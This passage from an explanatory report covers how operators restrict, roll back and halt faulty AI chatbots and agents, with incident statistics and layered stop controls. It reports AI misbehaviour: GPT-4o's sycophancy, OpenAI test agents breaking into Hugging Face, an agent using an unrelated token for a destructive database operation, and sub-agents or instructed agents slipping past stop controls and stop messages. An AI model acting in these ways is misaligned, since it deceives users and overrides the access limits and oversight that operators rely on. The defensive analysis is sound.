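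Google removed image generation from Google Earth but kept the maps and real satellite images in service, so this was a restriction, although Google called it "rolling back". *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) quotes the company's statement that professionals had been using the tool for useful purposes, so they lost something useful. The company also noted that other users of Google Earth had never seen the generated images, which carried a watermark. The problem was that people shared screenshots of the images, and those screenshots stayed in circulation after Google removed the tool.

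Such quick removals are no longer unusual. In *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, Stan (2026) discusses the Google Earth case alongside an Instagram photo tool that Meta withdrew after a week.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger or rash plans. OpenAI had no single function to switch off, because the fault could appear in any conversation on any subject. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

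OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full timeline:

- On Thursday 24 April the company began to release the update, and it finished on Friday.
- By Sunday user feedback and internal signals had convinced it that the model was misbehaving.
- Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the program sends to the model with every conversation.
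- On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users therefore had the faulty version for about four days after the release was complete, with altered instructions for the last part of that time. OpenAI could change the instructions quickly because it didn't have to replace the model, but this only partly fixed the problem. The rollback was slower because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. It also removed whatever the update had improved, such as the use of fresher data.

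OpenAI could roll back before it understood the cause, because restoring the old version removed all the new version's changes at once. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the fault. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. Removing that change alone might not have been enough.

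It is harder to establish that the rollback worked, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks. It had released the update after a small group of users tried it and apparently liked it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. If users reward flattery, their ratings might well fall after a successful rollback.

The older version had the problem too. Over nearly a month in May 2025, after the rollback, ChatGPT persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that he had made world-changing discoveries. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of their conversation. The case suggests that OpenAI had returned to a less flattering version rather than a safe one. It doesn't show that the rollback failed, because one case can't establish how common such conversations were before and after. The length of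 the exchange also recalls Bing Chat, and going back one version does little about a fault that builds up over a long conversation.

### Grok's public replies

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it privately, and it also replies publicly on the social network X when users mention its account. On 8 July 2025, it began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler" in those public replies.

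In its apology, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that accidentally restored old instructions. These changed how Grok interpreted X users' posts, and Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds that the bot drew on existing posts even when they were extremist. The faulty code ran for 16 hours, about as long as Tay's first run.

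The first restriction on Grok may have been too narrow, since xAI soon widened it. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok appeared to stop giving public text answers by Tuesday afternoon but kept generating images, and that the images later stopped too. xAI does not seem to have explained why the images stopped. One plausible reason is that images can contain text, so Grok could still have used them to publish slogans.

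Private conversations with Grok continued throughout. According to LatestLY's *Grok explains why it stopped replying to users on July 8*, xAI said the fault was in code separate from the language model. If that is right, it was reasonable to leave private chats running, because the same model could run safely in chats that did not use the faulty code. Outsiders had no way to check this at the time.

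xAI removed the old instructions, rebuilt the surrounding system and promised to publish the new system prompt. But it had already promised better safeguards that spring. In May an employee had bypassed the company's code review, and Grok had begun to insert false claims about crimes against white South Africans into unrelated conversations. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the bot appeared to behave normally the next day. That repair dealt with one unauthorised change. The July fault arrived through a different update, so the earlier fix, however sound, did not prevent it.

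### What a partial stop depends on

An operator can restrict a function only if it can be separated from the rest of the service. Google could do this with images of people in Gemini, and DPD could do it with the AI part of its chat. Engineers can prepare by adding feature flags, which are settings that turn a function off without a new software release. A rollback requires an earlier version that is known to be good, or at least better, and OpenAI had one. Google could not have solved the Gemini problem as easily with a rollback, because the feature was only three weeks old and may never have had a good version.

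To restrict a chatbot, the operator has to know where the fault occurs, and to roll it back, when the fault began. Neither requires a full understanding of the cause, as OpenAI's case shows. Restriction was the right tool for xAI, which could separate out Grok's public replies and identify the update that had broken them. But its first restriction was too narrow, because xAI assumed the fault was confined to text.

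Restricting a chatbot by topic is especially unreliable, because the software has to recognise the topic. America.gov, a chatbot that the US government launched on 29 September 2026, at first answered that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election. By the next day it was declining the same question, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Yet it still contradicted President Trump's claim about record inflation. Whether officials changed the bot on purpose is unconfirmed. If they wanted to stop it from contradicting the president, their restriction covered elections but not economics.

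Sometimes it takes weeks to find out what to roll back. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude, Anthropic's model, had got worse at programming. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a month-long investigation that found three separate causes: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a storage fault that discarded its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write more briefly. The problems affected Claude Code and two other products, but not developers who called the model directly, which suggests that they lay in the software around the model. Undoing only one of the three changes would have left the other two in place, so an engineer could easily have concluded that the rollback had failed.

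For a restriction to be enough, the operator must also regard the output as a fault. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of others, including children, without their consent. Masnick and Bode of Techdirt recount that Musk first joined in by asking for a picture of himself in a bikini, and later warned that people who misused the tool would face consequences. In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of his companies. Their central allegation is that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). If this is true, the mode was a separable function that xAI could have turned off early with little engineering, but the company had no reason to while it considered the pictures a selling point.

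Speed matters more once a system can act as well as talk. Suppose the online shop's faulty agent pays out one wrongful €60 refund a minute. The shop would lose €86,400 during a rollback that took 24 hours, as OpenAI's did. It should first block the refund tool, which takes moments, and then restore the earlier instructions. OpenAI followed much the same order, changing the system prompt on Sunday night and beginning the rollback on Monday.

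## How often are harmful AI systems stopped, and by whom?

For a broader picture than famous cases such as Tay's can give, Perez went through the AI Incident Database and checked what, if anything, had stopped each system. In about 80 per cent of the incidents he analysed, nothing had stopped the system. Companies, agencies and courts accounted for most of the stops that did occur, while switches built into the system accounted for few.

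### How Perez coded the incidents

The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. In May 2026, when Perez collected his data, it held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and applied the rules to the other 1,400. He excluded 187 of these because AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

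Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first reading. Each read the database's summary of an incident and up to eight reports about it, without seeing the other's answers. They had three questions to answer:

1. Was the AI system central to the harm?
2. What, if anything, stopped it?
3. Could something have stopped it, and if the means was missing, was the gap in the technology or in the law?

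Where the models disagreed about agentic systems or physical harm, Perez decided the case himself. He settled many of the other disagreements with six written rules. For the rest, he counted a stop whenever one of the models had found one, which works against his argument that stops are rare.

Perez fixed the three questions before the coding began. He set the procedure for settling disagreements later, and registered it publicly after both models had finished and he had looked at their disagreements on 200 incidents, but before he resolved the full set. This is weaker than registering everything at the outset, but much better than choosing the rules after seeing the totals.

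### The incidents without a stop

Perez found no stop in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80 per cent. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of cases, and their disagreements have little effect on the result. Resolving the contested cases the other way raises the share without a stop to about 86 per cent, and the share is 82.6 per cent among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. The models can also agree and be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 agreed cases, chosen for their difficulty, and changed five. Still, coding errors would have to fall very heavily in one direction to overturn the finding that most incidents had no stop.

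The definition of a stop matters more. Perez does not count a withdrawal that follows a completed harm. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop. The rule looks hard to apply evenly, since he did count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A study that counted any eventual withdrawal by the operator as a stop would probably find a rate above 20 per cent.

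A much looser definition gives a much higher figure. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for any reported response in 9,705 entries from three incident collections, including this one, and found at least one in about 71 per cent. But it counted apologies, lawsuits and promises as well as shutdowns, and did not check whether the promises were kept. The two results are consistent, since most AI failures in the news draw some reaction but few lead to an interruption.

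Both studies depend on what reaches the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that the database's editors had tagged only 48 with a response, such as a public acknowledgement from the developer. For most of the rest, a reader has to work out from press coverage what the company did. Popchanovska and colleagues add that engineering fixes and changes to monitoring mostly stay in internal documents. An operator that quietly switched off a faulty function could therefore appear in Perez's count as having done nothing.

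Like the list of famous chatbots, the database misses most of the systems that were stopped early, so the 80 per cent figure can't be read as the chance that an operator will fail to stop a faulty system.

### Who stopped the other 241

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| Order from an agency or government | 58 | 24% |
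| Court order | 41 | 17% |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| Technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay is one of the private decisions. The agency orders include the US Federal Aviation Administration's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. The database uses the term "AI" broadly enough to include that software, though few people would call it AI.

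Courts issued 28 of their 41 orders on public-law grounds, such as constitutional or human rights. In 2022, for instance, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. The other 13 orders rest on private law, such as contract. They include a 2020 Italian ruling that an algorithm for ranking Deliveroo's riders discriminated unlawfully and had to change, so a "stop" in this table does not always mean that the system was shut down.

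Perez concludes that institutions matter more than switches. His figures support this for harms that had already become public, but they probably understate what built-in stops achieve. Suppose the online shop's refund agent halts itself after ten refunds in an hour. If each refund is for a €60 lamp, the shop loses at most €600, and no newspaper reports it. Without the limit, the same fault might continue all weekend and end up in the database.

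The categories also leave out some of the technology used to stop systems. Each of the 76 private decisions had to be carried out somehow, and Tay's accidental restart shows what can happen when the method is poor.

### Missing authority or missing technology

Perez also assessed whether the 972 incidents without a stop could have been stopped. He judged that in 340 a stop was available but nobody used it, and that in the other 632 no stop was available but one was possible. He found no incident in which stopping was impossible even in principle.

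In 126 cases, he found that there was no stop because nobody had built the technology. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from a bright sky, and the driver died. No existing system could have recognised the trailer and braked in time.

In the other 506 cases there was a way to stop the system but, in Perez's view, nobody had the legal authority to require it. His example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew and challenged it in court. A judge can stop using a risk score by ignoring it, but the courts that heard the challenges did not halt the program's use, and no other body was responsible for suspending it.

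An unused stop is hard to distinguish from a missing authority. An operator can nearly always switch off its own system, but if it chooses not to and no law requires it to, a coder could reasonably pick either category. The models split this way on 273 of the 972 incidents, and across the whole set they agreed on feasibility only 60 per cent of the time. Perez put such cases under "unused" by default when no other rule applied, so by his own definitions the 632 is more likely too low than too high.

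Perez's finding that authority was missing four times as often as technology is less certain, because it depends on how he classifies deepfakes and other fabricated media. He counts harm from such media as a legal gap when the content spreads through platforms, reasoning that the main things missing are a duty to remove it and a remedy that works across borders. But he accepts that platforms cannot reliably screen the content in advance, and says that a reader who gives this more weight would call many of the cases technical.

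He tested the rule by counting as technical the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement between the models, which lowers the legal share from 80 to 68 per cent. This test is too weak, however, because the models also applied the rule as they coded, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting all 249 as technical would lower the legal share to 41 per cent, while leaving them out would give 67 per cent.

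Missing authority is probably the more common problem outside fabricated media, but whether it is more common overall depends on whether fabricated media cases are counted. Those cases have little to do with kill switches, because the victim of a deepfake usually wants a platform to take down a video, and switching off the program that made it would not remove existing copies.

### Agentic systems in the record

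The balance between law and technology reverses for agentic systems. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little human supervision, so the term covers robotaxis and patrolling robots as well as software. An assistive system helps a person make a decision. The counts below for stopped systems and unused stops are calculated from his percentages and totals.

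| Autonomy | Incidents | Stopped | Available stop unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Technology was missing in 30 of the agentic incidents and authority in only 5. But only 6 of those 30 systems were software agents. The rest were 15 vehicles, 8 robots and 1 system of another kind. Getting a car to recognise a hazard in time to brake is a different problem from cutting off a shop's refund agent, and six incidents are too few to say much about stopping software agents.

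The larger number in that row, 47, counts the incidents in which somebody could have stopped an agentic system but nobody did. Perez's default inflates this column somewhat, but the count still suggests that getting people to use a stop is at least as big a problem as building one, as it was on the escalator near Boston.

Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32 per cent of incidents against 18 per cent for non-agentic ones. Perez leaves open whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous. Another possible reason is that many of these machines need a permit. California's motor vehicle department, for example, suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing in 2021. Perez reports the difference in rates with caution because the models classified autonomy less consistently than they classified what had stopped a system.

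Perez classed only two of the 1,213 incidents as a system resisting its stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. In the other, from May 2025, Grok kept bringing up crimes against white South Africans. The Grok case looks like a doubtful example, since xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change.

The count is also out of date. In July 2026, two months after the data ends, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew the source.

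### What developers disclose about stopping their agents

Incident reports don't show which agents come with a stop control. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for one in the public documentation of 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that can run autonomously had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n.

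The other six fell into neither group. The question may matter less for some of them, since a chat assistant that waits for the user after each set of actions has a natural stopping point.

A product may have a stop control even if the AI Agent Index has no entry for one, because Staufer and colleagues worked from public information and did not run tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. The index's *Further Details* page describes a snapshot of 31 December 2025, and there seems to be no later edition, so the four products with no entry may have gained stop controls since.

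A documented stop button does not necessarily work. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account in its proposed seven-level scale of engineering maturity for agents. An agent can earn at most two levels from its code and documentation, and can go higher only if its safety behaviours have been demonstrated in actual runs. The Index's figure of 20 counts descriptions of stop controls, and nobody has checked how many of those controls halt the agent's work.

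Staufer and colleagues also found that on certain business platforms, the only documented option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A shop that ran one agent for refunds and another for delivery questions would then lose both because of a fault in the first. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily intervene while a task was running.

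A stop control also depends on someone noticing when to use it. Six of the business platforms let agents start on a trigger, such as an incoming email, and complete the task with no person involved. For 12 of the 30 agents, the Index found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. If the refund agent ran on such a platform, the shop might not learn of a fault until its bank reported it.

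## Where and how can a running agent be stopped?

An operator can stop a running agent at six main points: the model's output, the connections to tools, the server that runs the agent program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those machines, and the power supply. Most businesses can stop an agent through software themselves, but another company usually owns the processors and the power supply.

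Feldgoise and colleagues use a similar scheme. At each of their "intervention levels", one or more "intervention owners" have the technical means to stop the agent. An owner may have had no part in developing the AI system or deciding to use it. A shop that rents its servers, for example, depends on a cloud company to disconnect a processor.

| Stop site | Who controls it | Action | What halts | What may continue | What else it disturbs |
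| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's output | Operator | Ignore the model's requests | The agent's next action | Actions already under way | Almost nothing |
| Tool connections | Operator and the companies behind the tools | Block a tool or revoke its credential | Use of that tool | Other tools; orders the tool has accepted | Programs that share the credential |
| Agent program's server | Operator or its cloud company | End the program or shut down the server | The agent loop | Sub-agents on other servers | Other agents on the same server |
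| Model's servers | Provider, though the operator can cut its own access | Block access to the model | The choice of further steps | Requests the program has already received | Anything from one agent to every user of the model |
| Processors | Owner of the machines | Disconnect or isolate them | Everything running on them | Copies on other machines | Other work on the same processors |
| Power supply | Data centre or electricity company | Cut the power | Every machine on the circuit | Outside services | Every customer in the building |

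Stops lower in the table are usually blunter, though a site's owner can often choose how broadly to act. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a network can block a single address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them.

### A flag read before every action

The least disruptive stop is to ignore what the model asks for. Since the model only outputs requests, the agent program can decline to carry them out. Engineers usually do this with a feature flag. When the refund agent's model requests a refund, the check works like this:

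1. The agent program receives the request but does not act on it yet.
2. The program looks up the current value of two flags, one for the refund tool and one for the whole agent.
3. If both flags are on, the program submits the refund.
4. If only the refund flag is off, the program tells the model that refunds are unavailable, and the conversation goes on without them.
5. If the flag for the whole agent is off, the program leaves the loop.

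AI Engineer's *Agents Need Feature Flags* (2026), the written version of a conference talk by software engineer Sachin Gupta, recommends building these two kinds of flag before any other control. In one example, an operator switches off email during a conversation. The agent replies that it can't send emails right now and offers to draft the message for the user to copy.

Gupta advises that the program check the flag immediately before each action. Some programs read it only at the start of a conversation. In such a program, the change would have reached none of the forty conversations open on the Friday when the shop's agent went wrong. Removing the refund tool from the list that the program sends to the model is also not enough, because the model may already have requested a refund.

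Even then, the flag takes effect only when the program next checks it. If the agent has just started a twenty-minute database export, the program may not check again until the export ends. Gupta adds that some systems store recent model replies to save money, and may keep serving replies from before the change.

In Gupta's simulation of a runaway agent, an alert arrives after 15 seconds, an operator flips the flag at 22 seconds, and spending levels off at 30 seconds. These timings are illustrative and don't come from a real system. By Gupta's account, the incident behind the simulation happened in November 2025, when two of four agents got stuck in a loop for eleven days and cost $47,000 before a billing alert caught it. If the cost built up evenly, it came to about $3 a minute. Flipping a switch in 30 seconds instead of five minutes would have saved about $13, while noticing the loop a day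 earlier would have saved over $4,000.

Gupta also describes a setting that controls how much an agent may do alone. It can require a person to confirm each action with one click, so the shop may not need to switch refunds off completely. Clerks could keep paying genuine claims while engineers looked for the fault.

### One gateway for all tool calls

A flag works only if the agent program checks it. If the check has a bug, or another team wrote an agent program without the check, the agent keeps running. A tool gateway avoids this by moving the check into a separate program.

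The agent program then sends each payment call to the gateway instead of directly to the payment service. The gateway identifies the agent, applies the operator's rules, adds the credential for the payment service and forwards the call. To stop refunds, the operator changes one rule, and the gateway rejects the next refund call from every agent that the rule covers. Okta, which sells software that controls who can log in to a company's systems, describes a product of this kind in *Give every AI agent an identity*. Its Agent Gateway checks, among other things, that a user has delegated authority to the agent.

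Ideally, only the gateway holds the payment credential. If the agent program keeps a copy, it can still call the payment service directly, perhaps through old code that nobody updated. A gateway on the shop's network also can't block tools that the provider runs on its own servers, such as Anthropic's web search. This hardly matters for a refund agent, because a web search doesn't move money.

The gateway can't recall a refund it has already forwarded. A carelessly written gateway rule could also cut off every agent in the company at once.

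### Revoking credentials

An operator can also leave the agent running and take away its credentials. How fast this works depends on the type of credential. If the payment service gave the shop a simple key, the service normally looks up that key on every call, so deleting it there blocks the next refund. Many companies instead use tokens, which come from a central identity system and expire after a set time.

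The service that receives a token often checks it without contacting the issuer. It verifies the issuer's digital signature and reads the expiry time, both of which are in the token. This makes each call faster, but a token can keep working until it expires, even after the issuer has cancelled it.

According to an Okta support page, an administrator who uses the company's kill switch for AI agents has to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues the agent's tokens. After that, the agent can't obtain new tokens, but existing tokens remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them.

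Okta's switch also has no automatic trigger, so somebody has to notice the problem first. The company advises customers who need a near-immediate response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure for staff. It plans to add automatic triggers.

In a separate announcement, Okta promises a feature called Universal Logout that can "instantly revoke all access tokens" when an agent strays from its task. This may be consistent with the support page, since Universal Logout could be one way to carry out the explicit revocation. But an administrator who follows only the three steps will leave working tokens behind. "Instantly" is Okta's description, and revocation can be instant only for services that check whether a token is still valid or accept a logout signal.

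Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay. A five-minute token leaves at most five minutes of access. However, the agent must renew it twelve times an hour, and an outage at the issuer will halt the agent sooner.

An operator can also revoke only the credentials they know about. Gupta cites an incident at Pocket OS in which an agent reportedly took an unrelated token from another file and used it for a destructive database operation. Disabling the credentials meant for the agent would have left that token working. An operator therefore needs a list of every credential the agent program can read, including those it was not meant to use.

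### Ending the program

The operator can also end the agent program itself by logging in to its server or using the cloud company's control panel. The operating system can signal the program to close, which lets it save its progress first, or end it immediately. Either way the loop stops, because no software is left to call the model or carry out its requests.

Many servers automatically restart a program that stops, in case it has crashed. An operator who stops an agent also has to turn this feature off, or the agent could restart within seconds with the same faulty instructions. Any refund the payment service has already accepted will still go through, even after the agent stops.

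Shutting down a server to stop one agent also stops everything else running on it. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, says that on most platforms an operator can only shut down the whole environment in which the agents run. According to MuleSoft, this takes several minutes and also stops agents that are working properly. MuleSoft has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells an alternative, but Staufer and colleagues found the same limitation on some business platforms.

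MuleSoft's alternative, Agent Kill Switch, can stop an agent at four scales. In the refund shop they would correspond to the following:

- **Request:** one refund that looks wrong
- **Session:** one customer's conversation
- **Agent instance:** one running copy of the refund agent
- **Tenant:** everything the shop runs on the platform

MuleSoft stops an agent instance by blocking its traffic at every model proxy, the gateway between agents and models. Other agents also refuse the instance's requests. MuleSoft's description focuses on these two kinds of traffic, so buyers may want to ask whether the product also interrupts tool calls already in progress.

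MuleSoft says that a single "Restore" command returns the agent to the exact state it was in, so a false alarm delays the agent by only a few seconds. No independent test supports this figure, and the command can restore only the agent's own state. By the time the agent resumes, a customer may have withdrawn the claim, or a clerk may have paid it.

### Blocking access to the model

The agent program can't choose its next step without the model, so cutting the connection between them also halts the loop. On 3 November 2026, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a control that cuts this connection. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), it works through CrowdStrike's own gateway or a connected one from another company. The agent loses access to its models, while the model provider's service keeps running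 for everyone else.

At launch, CrowdStrike's product seems to have let customers stop an agent at only one site, although the company's publicity describes something more powerful. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its network access. EconoTimes reports that the company had given no date for terminating agents on users' devices and was still developing controls for cloud systems and login identities. CrowdStrike's (2026) own summary of the release mentions control over model access and a "foundation" for wider containment.

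A block on the model doesn't cancel requests that the program has already received. If the model's last reply contained three refund requests, the program may still submit all three. The program may also switch to another model, a fallback that Gupta recommends preparing in case a provider has an outage. A deliberate block can look exactly like an outage to an ordinary program, so the operator should also disable the fallback, or block every route to every model.

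The provider can also stop an agent by suspending one customer's account or withdrawing the model from everyone. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The publicly released model became available worldwide again on 1 July. Until then, any agent built on it had to stop or change models, even if it was working well.

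An operator can also run a model on its own machines if the developer has published the files, as Meta did with Galactica. No provider can then cut off access.

### Processors and power

The owner of the processors can disconnect them or isolate them from the network. An isolated machine may keep running the agent, but the agent can't reach outside tools.

On 28 September 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) introduced its Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines software controls with hardware monitoring, according to Mascellino's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). The platform confines each agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the operating system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that separate hardware can quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox.

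A monitor on a separate chip doesn't depend on the computer it watches. If the server's operating system freezes or an intruder takes it over, the chip can still cut the server's connection, whereas a monitor running on the same system may fail too.

In *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, NVIDIA (2026) claims that the monitoring part of its system can contain threats "in milliseconds". This time is presumably measured from when the system detects a threat, so it excludes any delay before detection. A hardware monitor would probably do little for the refund shop. A wrongful refund uses the same connection and valid token as a proper one, and only someone who knows about the parcel can tell them apart.

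Cutting the power affects the most people and is hard to do thoroughly. Data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the mains supply fails, so somebody has to shut those down too. The shop's agent program, the model and the payment service may run in three different companies' buildings, in which case switching off the electricity in the shop's own office would stop none of them.

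Broad stops make more sense when nobody knows which program or account is responsible. Feldgoise and colleagues write that a provider could stop a person misusing a commercial model by blocking their network address or restricting access to the model. An agent that has escaped from a contained environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader stops at once, and more coordination among those who control them.

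### Stopping sub-agents

An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, and give each part of its task. A sub-agent has its own loop and instructions, and sometimes its own credentials. Gupta warns that a parent agent may obey every flag while a sub-agent calls models and tools directly, without any checks. Switching off the parent then leaves the sub-agent running.

An operator can keep sub-agents stoppable by making every one use the same checks and gateways as its parent from the moment it starts. The operator also needs a current list of the sub-agents and their tokens, because revoking the parent's token won't necessarily revoke theirs. The identity system may treat the tokens as unrelated.

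### The refund agent with two sub-agents

Suppose the shop's refund agent now has two sub-agents. Sub-agent A handles lost parcels and runs on the shop's server beside the parent. Sub-agent B handles damaged goods and runs on a supplier's server. The parent and A read the refund flag before every action and send all their tool calls through the shop's gateway. B reads the flag only when it starts, and calls the payment service directly. All three use the shop's account with the model provider.

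At 10:00 both sub-agents receive new tokens for the payment service, valid for 60 minutes. At 10:15 the shop discovers that each is submitting a wrongful €60 refund every three minutes. The payment service pays these immediately. Another 40 wrongful refunds from the night before, worth €2,400 in total, are waiting in its queue and will go out at noon.

The table shows what happens if the shop uses one control at 10:15 and does nothing else until 11:00. It assumes that each reply from the model contains at most one refund request.

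| Control used alone | New wrongful refunds by 11:00 | What still gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 (€1,800) | Both sub-agents' refunds, and more after 11:00 with new tokens |
| Turn off the refund flag | 15 (€900) | B's refunds, because B does not read the flag again |
| Block refunds at the gateway | 15 (€900) | B's refunds, through its direct connection |
| End the programs on the shop's server | 15 (€900) | B's refunds, from the supplier's server |
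| Refuse new tokens | 30 (€1,800) | Both sub-agents' refunds until 11:00 |
| Refuse new tokens and revoke existing ones | None, or 30 if the payment service does not check for revocation | Emails and other actions that need no payment token |
| Block the shop's access to the model | At most 2 (€120) | One refund from each sub-agent's last reply |

None of these controls affects the 40 refunds in the queue. If the shop refuses new tokens, as in Okta's three steps, but leaves the queue alone, it loses €4,200 from 10:15 onwards. More than half of that comes from refunds the agent submitted before anyone noticed the fault.

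A better response combines several controls. The shop should ask the payment service to hold the queue, and can decide later whether to complete or reverse those payments. It should also refuse new tokens, revoke the existing ones and block access to the model. Then it can end the parent and A on its own server, and ask the supplier to end B. Some things will still get through:

- Money that the payment service has already paid out will stay with the customers unless the shop recovers it.
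- Each sub-agent may have sent a refund request just before the stop, at a cost of up to €120.
- The 40 queued refunds will go out at noon if the payment service can't hold them.
- Customers will keep any emails in which the agent promised them money.

In the worst case, where the queue cannot be held, the combined stop limits further losses to €2,520. The shop might do better by asking the payment service to suspend all refunds from its account. If the suspension also covered the queue, one phone call would deal with A, B and the 40 waiting payments. The suspension would also block refunds staff were making by hand, but that may be acceptable for an hour or two.

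Feldgoise and colleagues list questions that people ordering a shutdown may have to answer, including where the incident comes from, who owns the right control and how to contact them. Even this small shop may need to reach a supplier, an identity company, a model provider and a payment service. Perez proposes a legal duty to keep the ability to stop an agent at each site where a halt is possible. The shop's case supports this, since most of its controls did not reach B.

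### Messages that tell an agent to stop

Sometimes the person who wants to halt an agent controls no part of it. A website owner might find a stranger's agent collecting the addresses of the site's customers. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether text on a web page could make such an agent stop.

Lee and colleagues' benchmark, KillBench, contains 550 harmful instructions in eight scenarios, including collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. They placed a stop message on the second page each agent visited. They tried four kinds of message and recorded whether the agent halted at once, halted partway through the task or carried on to the end.

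The two most effective kinds of message made agents halt at once in about 47 and 46 per cent of runs, excluding runs in which the agent had already refused the task. A legal warning in plain language succeeded in 23 per cent, and the fourth kind in 4 per cent. The success rate also varied widely by model, averaging 46 per cent across all four kinds for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 9 per cent for Google's Gemma4.

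The messages worked less well on agents with standing instructions to ignore them. With one combination of model and message, the share of all runs that stopped immediately fell from 71 to 31 per cent. An operator who wants an agent to do harm could easily add such an instruction, so the method is weakest against the agents that website owners most need to stop.

The messages also stopped agents from doing legitimate work. Without any message, GPT-5.2 completed 79 per cent of 250 harmless tasks. With the message that stopped its harmful runs most often, it completed less than 1 per cent. The least disruptive of the effective messages cut its success rate to 22 per cent. An airline that put such text on every page would turn away many customers who use agents to book flights.

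Results outside the laboratory would probably be worse. Lee and colleagues made sure the agents saw the message unless they had already refused the task. In real use, an agent might never open the page, or its program might cut the text before the model read it. Lee and colleagues also ran each test only once and studied only agents that browse the web.

Removing an agent's access is more dependable than sending it a stop message, which works only if the model reads the message and ends the task. If a payment service cancels the agent's token and checks for cancellation, it will reject the next refund request whatever the model writes. A website owner can also remove access by suspending the agent's account or blocking its network address. Hugging Face also stopped OpenAI's test agents from its own side.

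Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the harm to legitimate agents by placing messages only where misuse would do the most damage, such as on payment pages and bulk downloads. A site that can identify those pages could also require a person to approve each payment or download, which would protect it even if an agent ignored the message.

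## How can an agent be paused and restarted without leaving damage behind?

Stopping an agent can leave work unfinished, and restarting it carelessly can do more damage than the stop did. Before restarting the agent, the operator has to find the unfinished work and resolve each piece.

### What a stop leaves unfinished

After stopping its agent, the refund shop could find any of these:

| Leftover | In the refund shop | How to settle it |
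| --- | --- | --- |
| Issued call | The payment service has accepted a refund that the order record doesn't show | Look up the refund at the payment service |
| Queued job | Forty refunds will go out at noon | Hold the queue and check each refund |
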